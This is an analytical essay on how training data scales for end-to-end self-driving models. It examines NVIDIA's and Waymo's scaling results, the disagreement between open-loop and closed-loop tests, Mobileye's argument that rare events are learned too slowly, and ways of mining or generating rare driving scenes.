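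The researchers built ten training sets, doubling from 16 hours to 8,192, each containing the one before. The full set covers more than 400,000 kilometres in over ten countries. To keep the model from scoring well by memorising streets, they divided the map into cells, grouped all drives linked by shared cells, and put each group entirely into the training, validation or test data. The test roads were therefore all new to the model, but the mix of motorways, city streets, darkness and bad weather was about the same as in training. This is a good test of driving in unfamiliar places, but not necessarily of handling unfamiliar events.

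The main measure was the distance between the end of the model's path and the human driver's position after three seconds. The average fell from 93.6 centimetres with 4,096 hours of training data to 91.2 with 8,192 hours. Naumann and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 extra hours of driving, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000.

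### Working through NVIDIA's curve

Their fit for this model is

$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396},$$

where $x$ is hours of training data and $y$ is the error, scaled so that the largest error in the series is 1. What follows is arithmetic on these rounded parameters, so it reproduces the published estimates only approximately.

At 8,192 hours, the term that depends on data is 0.0383 and the total error is 0.5813. An improvement of 1 per cent would bring the total down to 0.5755. The floor stays at 0.543, so the data term has to shrink to 0.0325:

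$$x = \left(\frac{1.358}{0.0325}\right)^{1/0.396} \approx 12{,}400 \text{ hours}.$$

That is about 4,200 hours more than the model already had. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Improvement on the 8,192-hour model | Extra hours from the rounded formula | Extra hours given by Naumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,200 | about 4,000 |
| 3% | 30,000 | about 29,000 |
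| 5% | 289,000 | 273,000 |
| 6% | 3.6 million | not given |
| 6.6% | unlimited | not given |

With unlimited data, the data term would fall to zero, leaving an error of 0.543, 6.6 per cent below 0.5813. The average miss would shrink from 91 centimetres to about 85.

Tesla's customers together drive 273,000 hours with FSD in about seven hours, so collecting that many hours is no obstacle for a company with such a fleet. Ten billion miles at 30 miles an hour would take about 330 million hours, and on this curve that much driving would improve NVIDIA's model by 6.5 per cent. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates the curve about 40,000 times beyond the data. Still, a small model would reach its limits long before a fleet of that size ran out of recordings.

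The 6.6 per cent cap may be too high or too low. Naumann and colleagues fitted curves to the data sets of up to 2,048 hours and predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, the prediction was 2,789 hours. If the final curve also underestimates the data needed, a 5 per cent gain will take more than 273,000 hours. But the last doubling of data reduced the error by 2.6 per cent, slightly more than the 2.0 per cent on the final curve, so the error floor may be lower than the fitted one.

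The cap on improvement also depends on how error is measured. Naumann and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the share of paths that ended more than two metres from the human's position. By the same arithmetic, that curve allows an improvement of at most 13 per cent. Large misses probably matter more for safety than a few centimetres of average error, so this result is mildly encouraging for data collection.

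### Larger models and different manoeuvres

Changing the model helped more than collecting data. Naumann and colleagues replaced the model's image-processing network, which had 11.2 million parameters, with one of 24.3 million. The larger version needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's error at 8,192 hours, or 63 per cent less. For lane changes, it needed 78 per cent less. This agrees with Waymo's finding that model and data should grow together, and it means the roads themselves can't have set the earlier cap.

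The team also fitted separate curves for different manoeuvres. On these curves, going from 16 to 8,192 hours of data cut the error by about 42 per cent in lane keeping but only 30 per cent in lane changes. The error in turns, which needed a different formula, fell consistently until it began to level off at the largest data set. With that data set, the average error was still 1.73 metres in turns and 1.54 metres in lane changes, compared with 0.88 metres in lane keeping.

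Lane keeping made up 91.8 per cent of the data, turns 5.2 per cent and lane changes 3 per cent, so an extra hour with the same mix mostly adds examples of what the model already does best. The mix also makes improvements in the rarer manoeuvres hard to see in the overall error. When the team added cameras facing left and right to the 512-hour model, its errors in turns and lane changes fell by 4 to 5 per cent, but the overall error hardly changed.

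Later studies found similar flattening with much larger models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), also from NVIDIA, reports results for a model with half a billion parameters trained on different amounts of data. Its average error was 0.880 metres after training on 500,000 video clips and 0.874 metres after training on two million, an improvement of less than 1 per cent for four times the data. However, both runs used the same number of training steps, so the model trained on each clip fewer times in the larger set, and longer training might have produced a larger difference.

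Li, Huang and colleagues (*STELLAR*, 2026) studied perception instead of planning, using 50 million examples from Waymo's driving logs and models of up to 500 million parameters. More data always lowered the error, but by less and less. They attribute the shrinking gains to the quality of the labels, most of which came from another model, and to the redundancy of driving data "even across distinct segments". Redundancy would help explain why Waymo, NVIDIA and others keep finding diminishing returns, since a second drive along the same quiet street adds hours of data but little new information.

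### Why the closed-loop results differ

Naumann and colleagues also tested their models in NVIDIA's photorealistic simulator. They used two highway scenarios with little traffic, in which the main task was to stay in lane, and measured the average distance before the car left the drivable area. This distance grew as training data increased to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, even though the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. The plateau remained when they varied the training images to reduce the difference between real and simulated scenes, and when they enlarged the planning part of the model. They note that a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found a similar plateau in its closed-loop tests.

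A car that leaves the road after one kilometre at 100 kilometres an hour has driven for 36 seconds. With thousands of hours of recorded driving, a shortage of highway recordings is unlikely to be the cause. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute the failure to small errors that carry the car into positions missing from its training data.

Waymo's models kept improving in closed-loop tests, but the experiment differed from NVIDIA's in almost every way. In simulation, Waymo's models received the same kind of processed data as in training, while NVIDIA's received rendered images that may differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. Waymo's models also had five seconds of history, and choosing among their 128 paths filters out the occasional bad one, while NVIDIA's produced a single path from the current images.

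Waymo also had about 55 times as many hours of driving as NVIDIA, and its largest model was about 130 times the size of its smallest. A Waymo run ended after 30 seconds, so a car could drift slightly without failing. In NVIDIA's test, the car kept going until it left the road, which makes slow drift decisive. That test had only two scenarios, so a peculiarity of either could dominate the result.

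Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so nobody can tell which mattered most. NVIDIA's plateau is weak evidence that more data can't improve driving in general, but much better evidence that a falling open-loop error doesn't guarantee better driving.

### The dispute over open-loop tests

Many researchers had already reached that conclusion by comparing different models. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports tests of five end-to-end models. The model with the smallest open-loop error did not drive best in closed loop, though the same model came last in both. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collects published scores for eight methods. Earlier work had found no reliable link between closed-loop driving and plain distance from the human path. An open-loop score that also covers safety and progress predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of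 0.90, although some methods still ranked differently on the two measures.

In that comparison, progress along the route correlated more strongly with closed-loop success (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45). Very cautious methods scored well in the open-loop test but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving slowly or running out of time. The tests therefore disagree partly because they penalise caution by different amounts. Guan and colleagues add that closed-loop results also depend on chance and on details of the simulator and the car's controller, so the open-loop test isn't always at fault.

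Baniodeh and colleagues have a reasonable reply to sceptics of open-loop error. Earlier comparisons involved models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, any of which could affect the ranking. Waymo's team kept the design simple and changed only its scale, and prediction and simulated driving improved together. Open-loop error could therefore be a useful sign that one design is getting better, even if it is a poor way to choose between two designs.

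But Naumann and colleagues also kept their basic design fixed, and their results diverged after 256 hours. More recent experiments with individual models raise similar doubts. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a model trained on open-loop data drove through a busy Frankfurt intersection for six seconds at a time. It collided in 1.43 per cent of runs when it followed one plan to the end, and in 14.04 per cent when it replanned every half second. Its training was the same in both cases, and the only difference was how often its own actions fed back into its next plan.

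*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes extra training for three driving models on situations they had handled badly. One model improved in open-loop tests but drove worse around pedestrians. Further training in closed loop reversed this decline. Engineers who use open-loop error to decide whether more data is helping should therefore check periodically that the car also drives better.

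### What average errors can hide

Both scaling studies report averages, which don't show how performance in rare, dangerous events changes with data. Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's logs and found a rare scene in only about one mile in three thousand. If that share also applied to NVIDIA's test data, and a new model ended up three metres further from the human path in every rare scene, the average error would rise by one millimetre. The last doubling of NVIDIA's data lowered the average error by 24 millimetres, so it could keep falling while the model got worse in every rare scene. Performance in rare scenes could also improve faster than the average, though Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue on mathematical grounds that learning is slower there.

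Neither study measures $g$, the share of unseen kinds of event that a model can handle. The value of Tesla's mileage largely depends on $g$. NVIDIA's separation of training and test roads comes closest, but a new street is usually easier to handle than a new kind of danger. To measure $g$, researchers would have to remove whole kinds of event from the training data and test on those. Waymo credits scaling laws for some of its progress, but it wrote in 2026 that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. It uses simulation to discover more of them.

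In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected 151 rare scenes from Xu and colleagues' data set. They asked annotators to judge whether the paths planned by three models introduced a danger that the human driver's path had avoided. The model with the smallest average error, 2.44 metres, added a danger in 65 per cent of scenes, while the model with the largest, 2.62 metres, did so in 51 per cent.

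The annotators were told to flag any plausible threat, including ones that might develop later, so these are not crash rates. The differences in average error are also small. Still, ranking the models by average error didn't help identify the safest one, even when all the scenes were rare. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show how more training data would have affected any of them.

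In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained imitation models on different amounts of Waymo's public data, up to about 80,000 short scenes, and separately examined the moments before collisions. In simulation, models trained on more data collided less often, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal values, where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If the classifier does this better than one working from the raw input, the model has extracted something useful about the other vehicle's motion. In runs that ended in a collision, the signal near the car stayed weak until the last second (ten steps). At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs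 to stop once it is braking hard. Models trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar delay, although they crashed so rarely that there were few cases to examine.

Some of this delay comes from looking only at collisions, since a model that detected the danger early would often have avoided the crash, and the case would not have been in the sample. The other findings don't have this problem. With more data, the models got better at discounting distant vehicles, but they still didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. They also left the road more often when the researchers removed all other traffic, which should have made driving easier. More data reduced this dependence on other traffic but didn't eliminate it.

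Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal values, either correcting a wrong prediction about another vehicle or placing that vehicle in the car's path. The imitation model changed its planned route appropriately in 36 of 59 cases. This suggests that in many cases the model could already plan a way around another vehicle once its internal prediction put the vehicle in the right place. The extra scenes had not taught it to make that prediction early enough to use.

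## Mobileye's argument that rare cases are learned too slowly

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue mathematically that models should improve more slowly on rare events than on the average driving that Waymo and NVIDIA measured, because examples of ordinary traffic keep disturbing what a model has learned about rare events.

Both men have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Amnon Shashua is Mobileye's chief executive, according to Mobileye's *CEO Corner*, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz is its chief technology officer, according to a Fondation Hadamard biography. Their essay and its companion, *Driving The Long Tail*, are company opinion pieces without peer review. Mobileye published them when it unveiled two tools for dealing with rare scenes, according to its *Diagnosing the Long Tail*. The two men already held this position in 2016,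 when their paper *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* described cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than a system built from meaningful parts. The new derivation is short enough to check directly.

### Noise from ordinary traffic

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry on an empty motorway. Half of drivers overtake and half stay behind, and both choices are safe. A model that has learned this perfectly gives each choice a probability of 50 per cent. Each recording shows only one choice, so training nudges the model toward overtaking after some recordings and toward staying behind after others. These nudges average out to zero, but their sum drifts, like the position of a person who steps left or right on each toss of a coin.

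Every recording of a rider lying in the road trains the model not to drive over the rider, but there are very few such recordings.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua model both effects in a small artificial neural network with one hidden layer. One common type of input makes up 90 per cent of the training examples and has two equally correct labels. The other 10 per cent are many rare inputs, each with one correct label. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each example or small batch to reduce the error on it.

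Consider the direction in the network's parameters that determines its answer to one rare input, which appears with probability $p$. After $T$ steps the input has appeared about $pT$ times, and its pushes add up to a signal of about $pT$. The pushes from common inputs point in unrelated directions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each one falls along the direction that matters, and after $T$ steps these random contributions add up to about $\sqrt{T/d}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

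$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network can learn the rare input reliably once this ratio reaches about one, which takes

$$T \approx \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

steps.

Suppose an event makes up one in a million examples and $d$ is 1,000. After a million examples, the network has seen the event about once. The signal is 1 and the noise is about 32, so the signal is too weak for the network to learn from. After a billion examples, the signal and noise are both about 1,000. The network therefore needs a thousand times more data than it takes to see the event once. For an event ten times rarer, it needs 100 billion examples, including about 10,000 of the event.

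The penalty depends heavily on $d$, because the required number of sightings is $pT = 1/(dp)$, which falls to one when $d$ is a million. Above that value, noise is no obstacle, and the training data only has to include the event. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't estimate $d$ for a real driving model, so their formula can't be used to calculate how many recordings of fallen riders such a model needs.

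### From one event to the whole tail

To get a scaling law, they assume that the rare events follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common event has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. Suppose the network has learned the more common events and none from the $i$-th onward. Its remaining error $\varepsilon$ is the combined probability of the events it hasn't learned:

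$$\varepsilon \approx i^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_i \approx i^{-\beta} \approx \varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}.$$

Putting this $p_i$ into the formula for $T$ gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ the exponent is 1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With $\beta = 1.25$ the exponent is 0.1, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much. As $\beta$ approaches 1, more data barely reduces the error.

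In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that learning things one at a time can produce a smooth curve in a related kind of network. The network learns each component abruptly, but many abrupt steps at different times add up to a smooth power law.

Only part of the slowness comes from noise. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analysed a learner that stores every example it sees and makes mistakes only on kinds it has never met. Its error is the probability that the next example is of a new kind, the same quantity that the Good–Turing estimate gives for Tesla's fleet. On a Zipf tail, this error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of $(\beta-1)/\beta$, twice Mobileye's. At $\beta = 1.25$, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, compared with 1,024 times at Mobileye's rate.

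A heavy tail therefore slows any learner that has to treat each kind of event separately, and in Mobileye's model the noise squares the factor by which the data must grow. Hutter's learner needs to see each kind only once, so the recordings contain enough information to learn faster. The extra slowness comes from how SGD uses them, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the obstacle a fundamental "information-theoretic" limit. Hutter's learner wouldn't work in a car, because no two camera images are identical, but a different training method could do better than SGD.

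### What an average hides

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's other objection would apply even without noise. Rare failures barely affect the average test error, and training also minimises an average, so it does little to correct them. If one scene in a million contains a fallen rider, and the loss on that scene is 100 times the typical loss, eliminating it would lower the average loss by only 0.01 per cent.

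The mean time between failures, a common measure of reliability, can be just as misleading. Two cars could each fail once per million miles, one on odd, isolated images that it would have handled in slightly different light, and the other whenever a rider is lying in the road, in any town and any weather. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the repeatable failure a disaster for safety, because a car should be safe across the range of scenarios and not just on average.

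If both cars' failures are equally severe, they do the same total harm, so the repeatable failure isn't necessarily worse. But its rate is harder to predict when conditions change. If the second car moves to a city with ten times as many motorcycle accidents, its failure rate may rise tenfold, while the first car's may hardly change. Engineers also have a better chance of fixing a failure they can reproduce.

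The choice of loss is also part of the problem, because distance in metres from the human driver's path doesn't measure injuries. Engineers could give dangerous scenes more weight in the average, but they would first have to identify the scenes in which the model fails.

### Does the noise persist in real training?

Engineers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, as training goes on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) lowered it tenfold over each run. Their models did noticeably worse when the schedule for lowering the rate was more than 25 per cent longer than the training run, which left the rate too high at the end. Smaller steps reduce random drift, so one might expect them to help a model learn from rare events.

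By Mobileye's own accounting they don't. If step $t$ has learning rate $\eta_t$, the signal is $p\sum\eta_t$ and the noise is $\sqrt{\sum\eta_t^2/d}$. Their ratio is never greater than with a constant rate:

$$\frac{p\sum\eta_t}{\sqrt{\sum\eta_t^2/d}} \le p\sqrt{Td}.$$

Changing the learning-rate schedule does not undermine the argument, because smaller steps weaken the signal along with the noise. The estimate also holds if each sighting corrects part of the remaining error instead of making a fixed-size correction. In the one-in-a-million example, keeping the drift small then requires a learning rate of about 0.002, at which the correction takes about half a billion steps.

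The noise may not reach the relevant parameters at all. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct for their network, the hidden units that handle rare inputs switch off when a common input appears. Training on that input doesn't adjust units that are off, so ordinary traffic would stop disturbing them. The noise estimate therefore depends on how long these units keep responding to common inputs during training. The appendix doesn't derive this, and the essay reports no training run. The companion essay calls the result a theorem, but the appendix estimates the sizes of signal and noise without proving that a trained network behaves this way.

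A real driving model shares parameters among many kinds of scene, so noise from ordinary traffic may well reach the parameters that matter for rare events. But sharing also lets the model learn useful things from ordinary traffic. Learning to brake for a stopped car, for example, helps it learn to brake for a person on the ground. Mobileye's network can't benefit this way, because its designers allow the labels of the rare inputs to be random, so learning one doesn't help with any other. In the notation used for Koopman's heavy tail, this sets $g$, the share of unseen kinds of event that a model can handle, to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks learn the tail even more slowly, because noise compounds across layers. They may be right about the noise, but deeper networks might also transfer more from one scene to another.

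Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) ran the closest independent test in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. They trained a small language model on text, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. The model made little or no progress on the rare words with SGD, but it improved on both common and rare words with Adam, a widely used method that scales the adjustments to each parameter separately.

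They found the same pattern with images. They started with a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images of each digit, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. These rare classes made up half of the data. Ordinary gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves.

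For this test Kunstner and colleagues used all the data at every step, which removed the noise from random sampling. Rare classes were still learned slowly because averaging multiplies each class's gradient by its frequency, so the gradient of a class with a thousandth of the examples is scaled down to about a thousandth of its size. The experiments support Mobileye's conclusion that standard training neglects rare cases, but point to a different cause. Giving rare classes more weight also helped SGD. All of these results concern how well models fit their training data and don't show whether they would recognise new examples of a rare class.

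Mobileye's derivation assumes SGD, but the language-model scaling laws that Mobileye wants to explain come mostly from models trained with Adam or a close variant. Switching to Adam wouldn't necessarily remove the noise Mobileye describes, because Adam rescales the signal and noise in a parameter together.

### The exponent below 0.1

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their theory explains a measured relationship, the "Chinchilla law", named after the language model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. According to them, error under this law falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 0.1. They calculate that with $\alpha = 0.1$, reducing error a hundredfold takes $10^{20}$ times as much data. The companion essay puts the figure at $10^{40}$ for a ten-thousandfold reduction.

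Hoffmann and colleagues' paper contains a different number. From more than 400 language models they fitted

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the word fragments on which a model trains. The exponent for data is 0.28, and it applies to the loss above a floor of 1.69.

The true exponent is probably higher still. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained an exponent of 0.366 with a floor of 1.82. The original researchers later confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early.

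An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor and found exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters.

The two kinds of exponent can describe the same curve. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, if a model is so large that its size no longer limits it, increasing its training data from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens cuts the loss above the floor by 57 per cent, from 0.458 to 0.197. The total loss falls only from 2.28 to 2.01, because most of it is the floor. A power law through those two totals would have an exponent of about 0.05, although the part that data can reduce falls with an exponent of 0.366.

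Mobileye's theory describes the part of the error that data can reduce, since its $\varepsilon$ goes to zero once the network has learned every rare event. It should therefore be compared with the exponents measured above a floor. The table shows how much the data requirement depends on which exponents are used.

| Exponent | Source | Data for 100 times less error | Data for 10,000 times less error |
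|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | about $10^{21}$ times | about $10^{42}$ times |
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, $\beta = 1.25$ | $10^{20}$ times | $10^{40}$ times |
| 0.25 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, $\beta = 2$ | 100 million times | $10^{16}$ times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues, above the floor | 14 million times | $1.9 \times 10^{14}$ times |
| 0.366 | Besiroglu and colleagues, above the floor | 290,000 times | 86 billion times |

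Going by the Chinchilla study, $10^{20}$ is too high by a factor of several trillion. The extrapolation from total loss also fails, because Kaplan and colleagues themselves note that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

A hundredfold improvement from ordinary data still looks out of reach, even for a company that already has a lot of it. Tesla's customers, driving 29 million miles a day, would need about 275,000 years to multiply its ten billion miles by the required 290,000. Smaller improvements need far less data. With an exponent of 0.366, a tenfold reduction takes about 540 times as much data, compared with ten billion times as much at 0.1. These exponents come from language, but NVIDIA fitted a similar one, about 0.4, for driving. In both cases the floor would remain, and language-model loss does not measure how often cars crash.

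The correction doesn't refute the theory. At $\beta = 2$, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe as a moderate tail like that of natural language, their formula gives 0.25, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28. But they can match almost any exponent below one half by choosing $\beta$, and they don't measure it for driving. Word counts don't establish the right $\beta$ for language either, because word frequencies roughly follow $1/i$, or $\beta = 1, at which the formula predicts no progress.

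Their derivation is one of a family of theories that trace power laws in the loss to power laws in the data, an explanation that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls popular. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead measured how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer preceding text reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these measurements alone, without fitting any parameters, they predicted exponents that closely matched the training curves of two types of language model on two collections of text. If their account is right, language models' slow progress isn't evidence for Mobileye's noise mechanism. Nobody has shown that either theory holds for driving.

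### What a single recording is worth

A fleet may record a particular danger only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asks whether fitting such an example helps a learner. He treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, including a long tail of rare ones. For example, photographs of birds can be grouped by angle and surroundings.

If only one of $n$ training examples is of a particular kind, that kind may be so rare that it will practically never return, or it may have a frequency of about $1/n$ and be likely to turn up again in the next $n$ examples. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to learn both kinds to do well on the ones that return. Feldman calls an example memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

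He also calculates the cost of failing to do this:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples not fitted}).$$

Here $\tau_1$ is roughly the average true frequency of the kinds that appeared once. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to $1/i$, it is about $0.47/n$, so a kind seen once will appear on average about 0.47 times in the next 50,000 examples. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. The best achievable error in this case is roughly 15 per cent, and a learner that failed to fit those examples would have an error about 7 percentage points higher.

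Experiments on images and language support the theory, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. The survey adds that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong. This matters for driving because the human driver in the only recording of a fallen rider may have reacted badly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of familiar parts.

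Feldman's result describes what an ideal learner would do, while Mobileye's describes what SGD does in practice. If both are true, a model would lose the examples it most needs to keep. But Feldman also notes that deep networks typically fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training data, including outliers. They are usually trained on the same data many times, whereas Mobileye's derivation assumes a new example at every step.

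The $p$ in that derivation is an event's frequency in training, which engineers can change, not its frequency on the road. If they show the one-in-a-million event once in every thousand examples, the estimate for $d = 1{,}000$ falls from a billion steps to a thousand. Repeating a single clip would mostly teach the model that clip, so engineers need many different examples of the same danger. Mobileye's new tools are meant to find or generate them.

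## Finding and generating more examples of a rare scene

Although riders rarely fall off motorcycles, engineers can choose how often such falls appear in a model's training data. If Mobileye is right that rare scenes have little effect on training because ordinary traffic is so much more common, raising their share of the data should help. Engineers can repeat the clips they have, search old recordings for similar ones, or generate new ones.

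Suppose a training set contains ten million clips, and one in a million shows a rider lying in the road. With 256 clips in each training batch, only about one batch in 3,900 includes a fallen rider. If one clip in a hundred shows a fallen rider instead, 92 per cent of batches include at least one. If the loss on these clips is 100 times the typical loss, the same change raises their share of the average loss from 0.01 per cent to about 50 per cent.

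However, for one in a hundred clips to show a fallen rider, the engineers would need 100,000 such clips, and they have ten. Repeating each one 10,000 times wouldn't give the model the variety it needs.

Raising the share also makes the model overestimate the probability of a fallen rider. Suppose a certain dark shape on the road is 1,000 times more likely to appear in a clip with a fallen rider than in one without. If one clip in a million shows a fallen rider in real driving, the chance that the shape is a rider is only about 0.1 per cent. A model trained on data where one clip in a hundred shows a fallen rider would estimate 91 per cent, and might brake hard when the shape is only a tarpaulin. Engineers know how much they raised the share, so they can correct a detector's probabilities afterwards. The correction is harder for an end-to-end model that outputs only a path.

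### How Mobileye's Meteor works

Meteor is a software agent that searches for a driving model's weaknesses. It relies on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Mobileye first had such a model write a description of about 120 words for each clip in a collection of millions of hours of driving. The model also scored each clip's rarity, visibility and complexity, and noted the weather, time of day and type of road. Meteor can then search the collection by text, visual similarity or these scores.

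When the driving model gets a training clip wrong, Meteor suggests a cause in words. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the suspected cause is that the model relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together, so it gives too little weight to a person whose legs are hidden by a barrier or bulky clothing. Meteor turns this into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", ranks the results and keeps the most informative clips.

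Meteor then runs the driving model on those clips. If the model does significantly worse on them than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds the clips to the training data. Otherwise, the original failure may just have been one odd frame. After retraining, Meteor repeats the search with the new model's failures.

When a weakness has too few recordings, Mobileye uses a generator called Genario to recreate the failure as a photorealistic synthetic scene and vary the light, weather, road layout, and the obstacle's shape and position. The company deliberately leaves out "black swan" events, which are combinations of rare conditions that it considers practically unrepeatable.

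Mobileye's May 2026 posts give no performance figures for either tool, but they specify what Meteor is designed to optimise, which readers can check on paper.

### The worst scenario instead of the average

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training distribution $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Classical boosting, a method developed by Freund and Schapire, repeatedly gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe its target as the worst single example, $\max_{x,y}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$. Their alternative, scenario boosting, targets the worst scenario:

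$$\min_\theta \; \max_s \; L_s(\theta).$$

A scenario $s$ is a situation described in words, such as a motorcycle rider facing oncoming traffic. $L_s(\theta)$ is the model's average loss over recorded or generated variations of that scenario. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest $L_s(\theta)$, and the model is then trained to reduce that loss.

Suppose a model's typical loss is 0.01. Its loss on fallen riders averages 3 over many variations, while one ordinary image with a wrong label has a loss of 10. The fallen riders have little effect on ordinary training because they add only 0.000003 to the average loss. Boosting gives the mislabelled image more weight, which pushes the model to learn the wrong label. Scenario boosting uses the average loss of a group of similar images. If the mislabelled image is in a group of 100 and the other 99 have the typical loss, the group averages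 about 0.11, so scenario boosting prioritizes the fallen riders.

The formula can select scenarios where there is nothing to fix, as Mobileye's own argument about uncertainty implies. When half of drivers would overtake a slow lorry, even a perfect model has an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that gives the correct answer a 60 per cent probability in a rare scene has a loss of 0.51 there, so the formula would choose the lorry instead. Engineers could subtract the lowest achievable loss in each scenario, but they would have to estimate it. The problem matters less for detection, which many of Mobileye's examples concern, because a person either is or isn't in the road.

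### Adding rare scenes to real training sets

Before Mobileye announced Meteor, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) had tested the basic idea in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They sorted recordings into 23 types of scenario. In their simulator, gains in safety had begun to slow between 200,000 and 700,000 training examples, so they tried changing the mix of data instead of the amount. They picked two types of scenario that their model handled badly, both involving side roads, and increased their share of a set of two million examples while keeping the total constant.

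Doubling the number of examples reduced the planning error in those scenarios by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent, and quadrupling it by 22.8 to 32.9 per cent. In the team's scaling law, error fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.188, so doubling the entire set should reduce the average error by about 12 per cent and quadrupling it by 23 per cent. For these two types of scenario, adding several hundred to a few thousand chosen examples reduced error about as much as adding millions of ordinary ones would be expected to.

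Jeon and colleagues cite the study as showing that adding rare scenarios works better than random sampling. That is fair for these two types, but the test was open-loop, and the model's training data already included plenty of side roads. Joining a main road is also more a difficult manoeuvre than an unforeseen danger.

*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) deals with a much rarer scene, a truck carrying large trees whose branches hide nearly all of the truck's body from behind. The paper reports fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving, or less than one ten-second clip in seven million.

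Their video generator had the same problem as the driving models, because ordinary training didn't guarantee that it could produce such a rare object on request. They trained it further on a set of clips, half of which showed the rare truck. To preserve what the generator already did well, they left its original parameters unchanged and trained only a small add-on. They then generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones, so that the truck appeared in about 1 per cent of the total.

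A detector trained only on the real clips found 1 per cent of the 99 marked examples of these trucks in the test data. Adding the generated clips raised this to 69.7 per cent. The detector's score on ordinary objects only moved from 66.7 to 66.8 per cent, so the extra trucks apparently didn't cause many false alarms elsewhere.

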